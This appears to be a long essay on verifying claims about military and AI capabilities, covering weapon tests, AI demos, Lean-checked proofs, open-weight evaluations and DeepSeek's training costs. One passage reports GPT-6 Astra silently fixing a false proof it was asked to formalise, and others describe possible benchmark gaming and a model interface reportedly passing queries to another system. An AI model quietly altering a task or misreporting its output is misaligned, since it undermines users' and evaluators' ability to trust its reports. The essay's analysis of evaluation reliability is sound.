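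### Tests against a cooperative opponent

Even a genuine hit may reveal little about how a weapon would perform in war, because the tester usually controls both sides. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), in tests of the US defense system against ICBMs, the defenders receive data beforehand on how the objects in flight should look to their sensors. An enemy would be unlikely to supply that data.

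Phil Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, made a similar complaint about the decoys, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. He said they looked like "specks of sand" beside the bright dummy warhead, so the interceptor could easily tell them apart. He added that the system had never hit its target at night. Samuel Greaves, then head of the Missile Defense Agency, replied that the agency tests against threats it expects adversaries to be able to use. He may be right, but his answer depends on an assessment of those adversaries that outsiders cannot check.

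### AI pilots

In April 2024 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and the US Air Force disclosed that an AI had flown the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16, in mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot in September 2023. The two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at speeds of up to 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could take over, but officials said the pilots had not needed to during the dogfights.

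Officials would not reveal who won, so the disclosure supports the claim that the software can fly a fighter safely at close quarters but doesn't show how well it fights. They may have kept the result secret because a poor record would be embarrassing, or because revealing an excellent one might help an opponent prepare.

The safety pilots also weaken the evidence that the software is reliable, because with a human ready to step in, a developer can test software that it would never trust to fly alone. A developer that flew an expensive jet with no one aboard would be risking more on its software, but outsiders would have to ask whether someone on the ground was flying it.

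Tests in 2025 left similar questions open. In May and June the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing let Helsing's AI agent, Centaur, fly a Gripen E fighter in simulated long-range combat. On the third flight the opponent was a real Gripen D. The agent manoeuvred the aircraft and cued the pilot on board when to fire. The companies disclosed this division of labour, which nobody could have seen from outside.

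In November 2025 the Turkish company Baykar announced that its uncrewed Kızılelma jet had shot down a jet-powered target with an air-to-air missile. In December an uncrewed Boeing MQ-28 did much the same in Australia. Boeing said the crew of a radar aircraft had supervised the MQ-28 and authorised its shot. Both tests are good evidence that an uncrewed jet can carry and fire such a missile. Neither shows how much of the work the software did, and without Boeing's account an observer would not have known what the humans did.

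The size of a drone swarm is poor evidence that its drones can respond to an enemy. In January 2026 the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV reported that a single soldier could control a swarm of more than 200 drones. If the report is true, the swarm must be at least partly automated, because one person cannot steer 200 aircraft by hand. But civilian light shows fly thousands of drones on routes that programmers have written in advance.

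### Telling autonomy from remote control

Radar can show that a missile flew 6,000 kilometres, which proves that it has that range, however its makers describe it. Radar can also show that an aircraft turned sharply to follow an opponent, but not whether software on board chose the turn, a person on the ground ordered it by radio, or the aircraft was following a route that its opponent had agreed to match.

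Two test conditions would help, but they have to apply to the same flight:

| Condition | Remote control | Scripted route | Autonomous control on board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers block all radio links to the aircraft | Fails | Can pass | Can pass |
| An outsider chooses the opponent's moves after engineers have loaded the software | Can pass | Fails | Can pass |
| Both at once | Fails | Fails | Can pass |

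A developer could pass the two conditions on separate days by using a script for one and a remote pilot for the other. If the aircraft flies under both conditions at once and still responds sensibly to its opponent, the remaining explanation to rule out is a human on board.

A government that wanted others to believe in its autonomous weapon could therefore disclose:

- a record of every radio transmission to the aircraft, preferably from receivers that an outside observer controls;
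- who chose the opponent's starting position and tactics, and when;
- time-stamped logs of what the sensors detected and which commands the software gave, so that inspectors could run the same software on the same inputs and compare the results;
- every occasion on which a human took control, selected a target or authorised a shot;
- the number of attempts, including failures and flights that the testers cut short;
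- the exact version of the software on each flight.

The software version matters because AI pilots change between flights much more than missiles do. Engineers changed over 100,000 lines of the X-62A's software across 21 test flights, so a successful test one month may not show what the next month's version can do.

Software also changes what an observer can infer from a test about the number of weapons. The Soviet Union would have had to build every extra R-7, but a developer can copy a working AI pilot at almost no cost. An observer who is convinced the software works should then count the aircraft that can run it, along with the missiles and trained crews those aircraft need. Satellites can help count the aircraft.

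Governments have good reasons to withhold much of this. A rival could learn from sensor logs which manoeuvres confuse the software, and from a public jamming test how long the aircraft can operate without a link. An inspector from a third country could examine the records privately, but the rival would have to trust that the inspector was competent and had seen the genuine records.

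## What can a live demonstration show?

An air force that reveals how its AI pilot fights helps its enemies prepare. A company loses much less by letting the public watch its model play a board game or prove a theorem, so a demonstration can be far more open than a weapon test. How much it proves depends mainly on five questions:

- Who chose the task, and when?
- Does the developer report failures as well as successes?
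- Did people help the system?
- Can outsiders repeat the demonstration?
- Can they check the result without trusting the developer?

### A match and a video

In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. The two sides had agreed beforehand to play all five, whatever the score. Lee chose his own moves and had strong reasons to try to win. AlphaGo won four games and lost one, and DeepMind could not have hidden the loss because people around the world watched each game live.

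Five games is a small sample, so the score was only modest evidence that AlphaGo was a better player than Lee. If they had been equally strong, AlphaGo would still have won at least four games about 19 percent of the time. But the score was overwhelming evidence that a computer could compete with top professionals, which many experts had doubted. A program with a 5 percent chance of winning each game would have won four or more only about three times in 100,000.

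Outsiders could not run AlphaGo and had to trust that DeepMind's staff were not choosing its moves. But almost no one could have beaten Lee Sedol 4–1, so secret human help was not a plausible explanation for the win.

In December 2023 Google published a six-minute video in which its new model, Gemini, seemed to watch a person's hands through a camera and talk with them about what it saw. Google's staff had actually given the model still images and typed prompts, then edited the results together. In one scene Gemini appeared to recognise a game of rock, paper, scissors from the hand gestures alone, but a Google blog post showed that the prompt had included a hint that it was a game. Google disclosed in the video's description that it had shortened the answers and cut the delays, but did not mention that the prompts were typed.

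Google said the prompts and answers were real. If so, the video was evidence that Gemini could interpret a few well-chosen pictures, but not that it could follow live video. Google and its competitors have since released models that can, but viewers in 2023 couldn't tell from the video how close Google was to having one.

### How many attempts were there?

As with missile tests, hidden failures make a success less informative, and even an unedited recording may be the best of many. Suppose a system succeeds once in ten attempts. The chance that it fails thirty times in a row is 0.9^30, or about 4 percent, so it has about a 96 percent chance of succeeding at least once in thirty attempts. A system that succeeds nine times in ten would almost certainly do so too, so a recorded success favors the better system by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.04. If the developer had announced a single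 attempt in advance and it succeeded, the ratio would be 9.

Failed missile launches are expensive and often visible from abroad, while a failed attempt by an AI model may cost a few dollars and leave no trace outside the company. If a model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, a developer that makes 300 attempts has a 95 percent chance of getting at least one success to show.

The mathematician Terence Tao has made the same complaint about AI results in his own field: "Successes are announced and failures are not." *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Tom Adamczewski and Thomas Bloom, quotes him in explaining why they built a test that reports both. Adamczewski works at Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, and Bloom runs a website that collects the questions of the mathematician Paul Erdős. For the test, Bloom picked 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and that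 he considered especially interesting and difficult. Nobody had found the answers, so no model could have memorised them.

Each of five models then made one attempt at every conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, and the other four solved none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture, but the researchers did not count it because the solution turned out to have cost $405. They had metered Astra's spending at an older model's rates because its own prices were not yet public.

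The researchers also made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different setups. Across all attempts it solved five conjectures, as Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports:

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
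| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra made another 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures and solved none. If a company had done all this privately and announced only the five solutions, outsiders could not have known whether Astra had tried five conjectures or 68.

The first score, 2 of 68, shows what the model does in one try on a fixed budget, so it is the one to use when comparing models. The second shows what a determined user with more money might get. The first run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solved conjecture, while all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or more than $44,000 per solved conjecture. The second score also depends more on luck. If Astra's true chance of solving problem 548 on each attempt is one in three, three attempts would solve it only about 70 percent of the time.

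The results also show a weakness in the thirty-attempts calculation, which assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time and never solved most of the others. A developer who wants an impressive demonstration from such a model gains more by choosing the right problem than by repeating the attempt.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. Mathematicians would need years to read them all, but many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics. Lean's core accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or earlier steps under fixed rules, so it rejects a long, plausible argument with a gap that a tired reader might miss. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

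A formal proof is unusually strong evidence because a developer whose model cannot prove a theorem has almost no chance of producing a Lean proof of it by bluffing, and anyone with a computer can repeat the check. Hidden failures also matter less. If the model produced a thousand faulty proofs before the good one, the theorem is still true, although the result took more computation than it appears to have taken.

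Someone could still cheat by proving a theorem that only resembles the conjecture, redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial, or assuming the conclusion. Epoch AI therefore used a checker that compares each submission with a trusted copy of the statement and rejects all three tricks. Its researchers assume that Lean itself has some bugs, but expect them to let a false proof through very rarely.

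By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures on Bloom's list, many of them through OpenAI's release, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). OpenAI's model had therefore solved at most a quarter of the list, which OpenAI did not choose. Nobody outside the company knows how hard OpenAI tried to solve the rest.

### Is it the right theorem?

Lean cannot check whether the code expresses the question mathematicians meant to ask. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an Erdős problem whose answer depends on the meaning of "density". An AI agent disproved the conjecture under one meaning and proved it under another, and the problem remains open under a third.

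OpenAI's best-known claim raises the same issue. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, one of which is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof that the fluid's speed can grow without limit in a finite time. In the proof, an outside force pushes the fluid. Clay's rules allow this, so the proof answers the prize question, but it left open what happens without such a force.

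On 11 September, Clay said the problem had "apparently been settled" and promised an unhurried review, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. Clay's rules allow it to consider a solution for the prize only after the solution has been in print for two years.

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, October 2026) compares OpenAI's Lean code with its written paper and finds that the two do not match. For example, one estimate in OpenAI's paper needs control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five, so the Lean result is weaker. To show how easily such mismatches arise, the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a true statement about a cubic polynomial and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The model corrected the mistake without saying so and returned a valid proof.

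The three mathematicians do not claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two different proofs. The mismatch is a problem for anyone who wants to learn from the paper, but it does little to weaken the claim that OpenAI's system proved the theorem.

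OpenAI's next major claim came on 26 October, when it said a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory is mathematically sound. Physicists use the theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and proving it sound is the first half of another Millennium problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* describes how five outside physicists convened by OpenAI checked that the Lean code matched the problem and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. They have published the code but not the model's 1,147-page written proof, which they do not claim to understand fully. OpenAI picked the physicists, but other experts can now check their judgment against the code.

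The most thorough outside check so far came later that month. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released 17 million lines of Lean code that he said proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked with Claude, Anthropic's model. Anthropic was about to list its shares, so it had an obvious interest in impressive results, but others could check the proof without trusting the company. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Mathlib, Lean's public library of mathematics, already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several separate checkers accepted the proof.

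On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a 79-page paper claiming to settle the Navier–Stokes question for fluids with no outside force. They left out a file of numerical data that readers need to check a key step. Until they release it, that claim deserves much less weight than the Riemann proof, even though Alpöge contributed to both.

### Who did the work, and what did it cost?

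A Lean proof is equally valid whether a model or a person found it. In the Navier–Stokes case, OpenAI says its staff gave different versions of the problem to different groups of AI agents. When one group solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and showed them that solution. They later used another AI tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents. It found the proof 88 hours after the effort began, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean. On this account, people steered the search and the model did most of the mathematics. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) describes the paper as joint work by mathematicians and AI models.

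According to Scientific American, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already developed the general approach. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of his and Alpöge's progress and adopted their method. OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen Buckmaster and Alpöge's unpublished work. At first it said it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models. Later it said an internal investigation had found that Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced the system. Outsiders cannot verify this without access to OpenAI's records.

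An earlier episode shows why it matters where a solution came from. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice president, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Bloom replied that the model had found solutions in published papers he hadn't known about. Finding them was useful, but it was weak evidence that GPT-5 could do original mathematics.

Costs are also hard to establish. OpenAI disclosed that its agents produced about 130 billion tokens (short pieces of text) while working on Navier–Stokes. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) cites an estimate by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz that a customer would have paid around $22 million for them. OpenAI released ten other results in August and put the cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not disclosed how many problems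 it had spent money on without success. A rival government would want to know which figure is more typical, because a model that solves hard problems for a few thousand dollars can work on far more of them than one that needs millions.

Questions of credit can arise outside mathematics too. Suppose a company announces that its model helped discover a new enzyme, and a university laboratory replies that it had studied the enzyme for years and had shared its findings with the model. The laboratory's complaint would give no reason to doubt that the enzyme is real. But if the model started from those findings, a much weaker model might have managed the remaining step. To judge that, outsiders would need dated records of what the laboratory told the model and what the model added.

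## How much does an open-weight release prove?

Publishing a model lets outsiders check far more than publishing a theorem or a video does. A language model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called parameters or *weights*, which training has adjusted until the model gives good answers. In an *open-weight release*, the developer publishes that file so that others can run and test the model. Willison (2026) reports in *DeepSeek V4* that the file for V4-Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 24 April 2026, holds 1.6 trillion parameters and takes up 865 gigabytes.

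### Why published weights are hard to fake

Suppose a developer claims that its model solves 80 percent of a certain kind of programming problem, when the true figure is 60 percent. An outsider downloads the weights, writes 200 new problems and runs the model on her own computer. The developer cannot have trained the model on the answers, because the problems did not exist when it released the weights. Its engineers have no access to her computer, so they cannot secretly help. The model has well under a 1 percent chance of solving even 140 of the 200 problems, so the test would almost certainly expose the false claim.

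If the developer disputes her result, a third person can repeat the test on the same file. The developer also can't take the evidence back. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that people can copy published weights, pass them on and run them where nobody can monitor them. AISI is worried about misuse, but those copies also stop a developer from quietly replacing a model that disappoints.

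An open-weight release is convincing because outsiders can test the model, not because the developer gives something up. A company that publishes an excellent model hands its rivals something it could have sold, while a company that publishes a poor one loses very little. A bluffer would therefore give up less than an honest developer, but testing can expose the bluff. In this respect a release resembles the Confederates letting Wilder count their guns, except that anyone can also keep a copy of the model.

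A model can score badly because the tester set it up wrong. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. CAISI therefore reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly.

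Weights also show what a model can do, but not how the developer made it. The developer may have relied on distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

### Testing through the company's own interface

Outsiders can use most leading American models only by sending questions to the developer's computers and receiving answers. The developer could change the model overnight, give a stronger one to customers it recognises as testers, or pass difficult questions to another system. A large company would risk its reputation by cheating this way, but a tester who sees only the answers may not be able to detect it.

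For the Chinese models in its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers. It warned that testing them through their developers' interfaces might give different results. It could test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models only through interfaces. Its evidence in comparisons between the two countries is therefore firmer for the Chinese models.

A developer can also offer the interface first and release the weights later. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)* (Willison, 2026) records that DeepSeek did this in August 2026 with a newer version of V4 Pro. Anyone who tested the model before DeepSeek released the weights was testing a service, and would have to rerun the tests on the weights to get the stronger evidence.

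### Reflection 70B

On 5 September 2024 Matt Shumer, who ran a small American company called HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B, which he called the best open-weight model in the world. He had made it by further training Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 on data from a start-up called Glaive. He published scores that matched or beat those of the best closed models on several tests, and he released the weights.

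Within days Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, reported that the weights did worse on a standard knowledge test than the Llama model Shumer had started from. Shumer said something had gone wrong with the upload, posted new weights, and gave some testers access to a private interface, where the model did better. But the testers could not tell which model was answering them, and some users reported signs that the interface was passing their questions to Anthropic's Claude. Glaive's founder, Sahil Chaudhary, denied this. In October he acknowledged that a bug in his testing code had inflated the scores on two mathematics tests.

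It remains unclear how much of this was deception and how much carelessness. A bluffer would have had little reason to publish weights that would expose him so quickly, which suggests that Shumer at least began by believing his own numbers. The cause hardly mattered to an observer, because the weights did not perform as he had said and the better results came only from a system that outsiders could not inspect.

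### DeepSeek R1

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a model trained to reason through problems before answering. DeepSeek said R1 performed about as well as o1, which OpenAI had previewed in September 2024. Developers could run R1 and see for themselves that it was good at mathematics and programming. Many people had believed that Chinese companies were much further behind.

On 27 January, shares of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, fell 17 percent. The company lost about $590 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company. The weights had already been public for a week. Investors were reacting partly to the sudden popularity of DeepSeek's app and partly to DeepSeek's claim of a very low training cost, which the weights could not confirm.

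The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’* compares the release of R1 to Sputnik. The comparison is common, and it is apt in a way that most people who make it probably don't intend. After Sputnik, people believed claims about missile production that the satellite could not support. Similarly, R1 proved that DeepSeek had a strong model, but investors went further and drew conclusions about future demand for chips.

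The size of the reaction to a model is a poor guide to its capability. V4 was far more capable than R1, but Trivium China (2026) reported that it "landed flat" despite the hype and clearly lagged behind leading American models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, but they are right that R1 affected people's opinions more than their work.

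### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI tested V4 Pro in April 2026 and published its results on 1 May. It ran the model on its own cloud servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and first reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It then compared V4 with American models on nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) in five subject areas. These are the scores on CAISI's own page:

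| Benchmark | What it tests | Public? | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | Yes | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | Yes | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | No | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad and research-level science | Yes | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
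| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | Yes | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract visual puzzles | Semi-private | 79% | 63% | No result | 46% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | School competition mathematics | Yes | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | School competition mathematics | Yes | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | School competition mathematics | Yes | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |

V4 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks and came within 5 points of it on two more. On the other three (the hacking puzzles, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2), it trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39.

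The two tests with non-public questions both show wide gaps, as one would expect if V4's training had fitted it too closely to public tests. But V4's widest gap behind GPT-5.5 is on the hacking puzzles, which are public. Some of the near parity also comes from tests that are too easy to separate the models well, such as school mathematics, where every model scores 90 percent or more.

CAISI combined the scores using a method based on item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students and questions. The method gives each model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)), so a model whose capability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI estimated these values from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then put capability on a scale where 200 extra points roughly triple the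 odds of solving any given task.

V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. If V4 has an even chance of solving a task, Opus 4.6 should therefore solve it about 75 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent. V4 performed about as well overall as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. CAISI concluded from this and from the trend lines for the two countries' best models that V4 was about eight months behind the most capable models available.

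The method assumes that a more capable model is more likely to solve any given task. The table doesn't fit that assumption very well, since V4 beat Opus 4.6 at mathematics but lost badly at hacking. When models have such different strengths, a single number depends heavily on how much each subject counts. CAISI gave the five subject areas equal weight and divided each area's weight equally among its benchmarks. If it applied those weights to these nine tests alone, the three on which V4 did worst made up half of the total.

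### What DeepSeek claimed, and what critics dispute

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), lists V4 at 80.6 percent on SWE-Bench Verified and Opus 4.6 at 80.8 percent. It also puts V4 slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 in competitive programming but behind Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on factual knowledge. CAISI reads these numbers as a claim that V4 matched American models about two months old. DeepSeek itself more modestly wrote that V4's reasoning results suggested a lag of "approximately 3 to 6 months", so the disagreement is smaller than a comparison of two months with eight would suggest.

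Some of the difference comes from testing conditions. CAISI gave V4 only 74 percent on SWE-Bench Verified, and says its scores on that test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, software tools and computing budgets.

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, object that just three tests produce most of the gap, and they question each one. CAISI ran V4 on only part of the hacking test and estimated the rest statistically. It scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard. PortBench is CAISI's own test, and outsiders cannot see the questions. They also argue that CAISI's simple setup understates what models can do with the specialised coding tools that developers train them to use. Models tested this way still seem unable to move a whole application to another programming language, yet somebody has moved Bun, a tool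 for running JavaScript, in a change of about a million lines. Brand thinks the true gap is smaller than Lambert does.

The secrecy of PortBench has no easy remedy. If CAISI published the questions, outsiders could check its result, but developers could then train on them and the next result would mean less. A neutral laboratory could run the test confidentially, though DeepSeek would have to trust the laboratory.

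CAISI is also part of a government that is competing with China and may like to hear that America is ahead. It is hard to tell which way that interest would bias the result, because agencies can also gain from making a rival look strong, as the US Air Force did during the missile gap. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results. It also published findings that favoured V4, including that V4 cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven tests where CAISI compared costs. Because the weights are public, laboratories outside the US, including in China, can rerun V4 on every public test in the table. The choice and weighting of the tests seem a better reason for doubt than the possibility that CAISI invented the scores.

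### Four months or eight?

Other organisations have produced shorter estimates. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), American policymakers took comfort in estimates of a lag of six to twelve months before the Chinese model Kimi K3 appeared in July. It therefore matters a good deal where such figures come from. (The lags in CAISI's July row count back from GLM-5.2's release to those of the American models that CAISI found similar.)

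| Estimate | What it covers | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | V4 Pro, five subject areas | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open model on each day from January to May, many benchmarks | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber tasks only | 6 to 7 months |

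Part of the difference comes from how the lag is defined. Suppose an American model comes out in August, nothing better appears until November, and an open model matches the August one the following April. CAISI's comparison with GPT-5 counts from the release of the matched model, which would put the open model eight months behind. Epoch AI counts from the day the frontier moved past that level, so the lag would be five months.

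Epoch also uses a lenient standard for catching up. It recalculates its capability index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counts an open model as caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of them. If Epoch required the open model to have the higher central estimate, the lag would grow from four months to six. Epoch says four months may be too low because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder to improve scores on public ones.

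AISI's range reflects two kinds of cyber test. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. The longer test was a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older, and V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was not at the frontier even when it came out. AISI treats the longer test as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. It also cannot tell whether the models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they could not sustain a long plan.

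The sources disagree on whether the gap is closing. It has narrowed on AISI's cyber tests, which put it at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It has grown slightly on Epoch's index, where the earlier average was three months. The newer cyber figure in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* is at the upper end of AISI's range.

All of these estimates describe past progress. A lag of four months means that today's best open model matches what the best closed models could do four months ago, but matching today's best closed models could take a longer or shorter time. AISI makes this point about Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen and which no open model had matched by July.

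"Four to eight months, and probably longer on unfamiliar tasks" is about as precise an estimate as this evidence allows.

### Stronger models, computing power and military use

An open-weight release proves that the developer can build a model at least as good as the one released. For example, on 5 August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which scores 140.8 on Epoch AI's index. Two days later it released GPT-5, which scores 150.0, through its own interface only. The 9.2-point difference is slightly larger than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Anyone who judged OpenAI by its open model on 6 August would have badly underestimated the company's capability.

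DeepSeek has more reason to publish its best work, since it built its reputation on open releases. Its released models may therefore be close to its best, but outsiders can't confirm that from the weights. The estimates above compare published Chinese models with published American ones, and either country may have better unpublished models.

The weights also don't show how many copies a developer can run. The file is the same whether one copy of V4 answers one person's questions or a million copies work for a government. Trivium China thinks a shortage of computing power is holding DeepSeek back, and reports that the company is seeking outside money for the first time, partly to buy more. A busy interface is weak evidence of such a shortage. DeepSeek left gaps in its comparison table because the interfaces for two Chinese rivals, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, were "too busy" to answer, but it had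 similar trouble with GPT-5.4, and that isn't enough to conclude that OpenAI is short of computing power.

Once the weights are public, an American agency with more chips than DeepSeek could run more copies of V4 than DeepSeek can. The release proves that DeepSeek has a capability by giving the same capability to everyone else, so DeepSeek's remaining advantage is its ability to build the next model.

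Outsiders can test whether a published model would be useful to an attacker. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per release. This shows what an army or a criminal could do with the weights, but not whether anyone is doing it. A military could also train a private copy on secret data, and the public version would look no different. Even the attack simulations are limited evidence about war, because AISI's simulated networks have no defenders who fight back.

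## Can claims about training cost and chips be checked?

Published weights show how well a model works, but not what the developer spent on it or whose chips trained it. Governments care about both. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. If a Chinese company can train a leading model for a few million dollars, or entirely on Chinese chips, those restrictions achieve less than their supporters hope. Training cost and chip supply also affect forecasts of what a company can build next. If it needed few chips for its last model, it can make many attempts at the next one. But it may struggle if it relied on a stock of foreign chips and now needs more of them.

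### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The best-known claim about cost comes from *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). V3 is the model from which DeepSeek built R1. The company counted the GPU-hours that it used (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour) and multiplied them by $2, an assumed rental price for Nvidia's H800 chip:

| Stage of training | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
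| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Teaching the model to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Final training to make it useful | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Directly below this sum, DeepSeek wrote that the figure excluded earlier research and trial experiments. DeepSeek also didn't give a purchase price for its cluster of 2,048 H800s. If each chip cost $30,000, the cluster would have cost about $61 million before networking and buildings. V3 also learned some of its reasoning from an internal model in the R1 series, and the total seems to exclude the cost of training that model.

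The $5.6 million therefore covers one successful training run by a company that already knew what to do, though many readers took it for the cost of developing the model. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, compares it with an estimate of $50–100 million for GPT-4 and calls V3 significantly more cost-efficient. But OpenAI had trained GPT-4 about two years earlier, on older chips, so some of the difference came from two years of progress.

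Outsiders can check the GPU-hours better than the dollars. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) points out that Meta needed 30.84 million GPU-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, a model of similar or lower quality. That is 11 times as many as V3, a gap that the models' designs can explain. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token. V3 is a "mixture of experts" that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, about one-eleventh as many as Llama. Anyone can confirm the size and design of both models from their weights.

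*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas to estimate that training V3 took about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to DeepSeek's figure. Its cost estimate is only $2.9 million because it assumes cheaper computing. At $4 per GPU-hour, DeepSeek's total would be about $11 million.

These checks make DeepSeek's figure plausible but don't prove it, because they depend on DeepSeek's own count of training tokens. If the company had trained on twice as many tokens, it would have needed about twice the GPU-hours, but the weights file would be the same size.

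DeepSeek has not published its total spending. In January 2025 the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the company's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, and said it was confident that more than $500 million had been spent on chips. It also thought DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H800's generation, some of them shared with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek. Outsiders cannot verify these numbers either. The servers are also used to answer customers' questions and train later models, so $1.6 billion is not the cost of V3 alone, but it is a better guide than $5.6 million to what a new competitor would have to spend.

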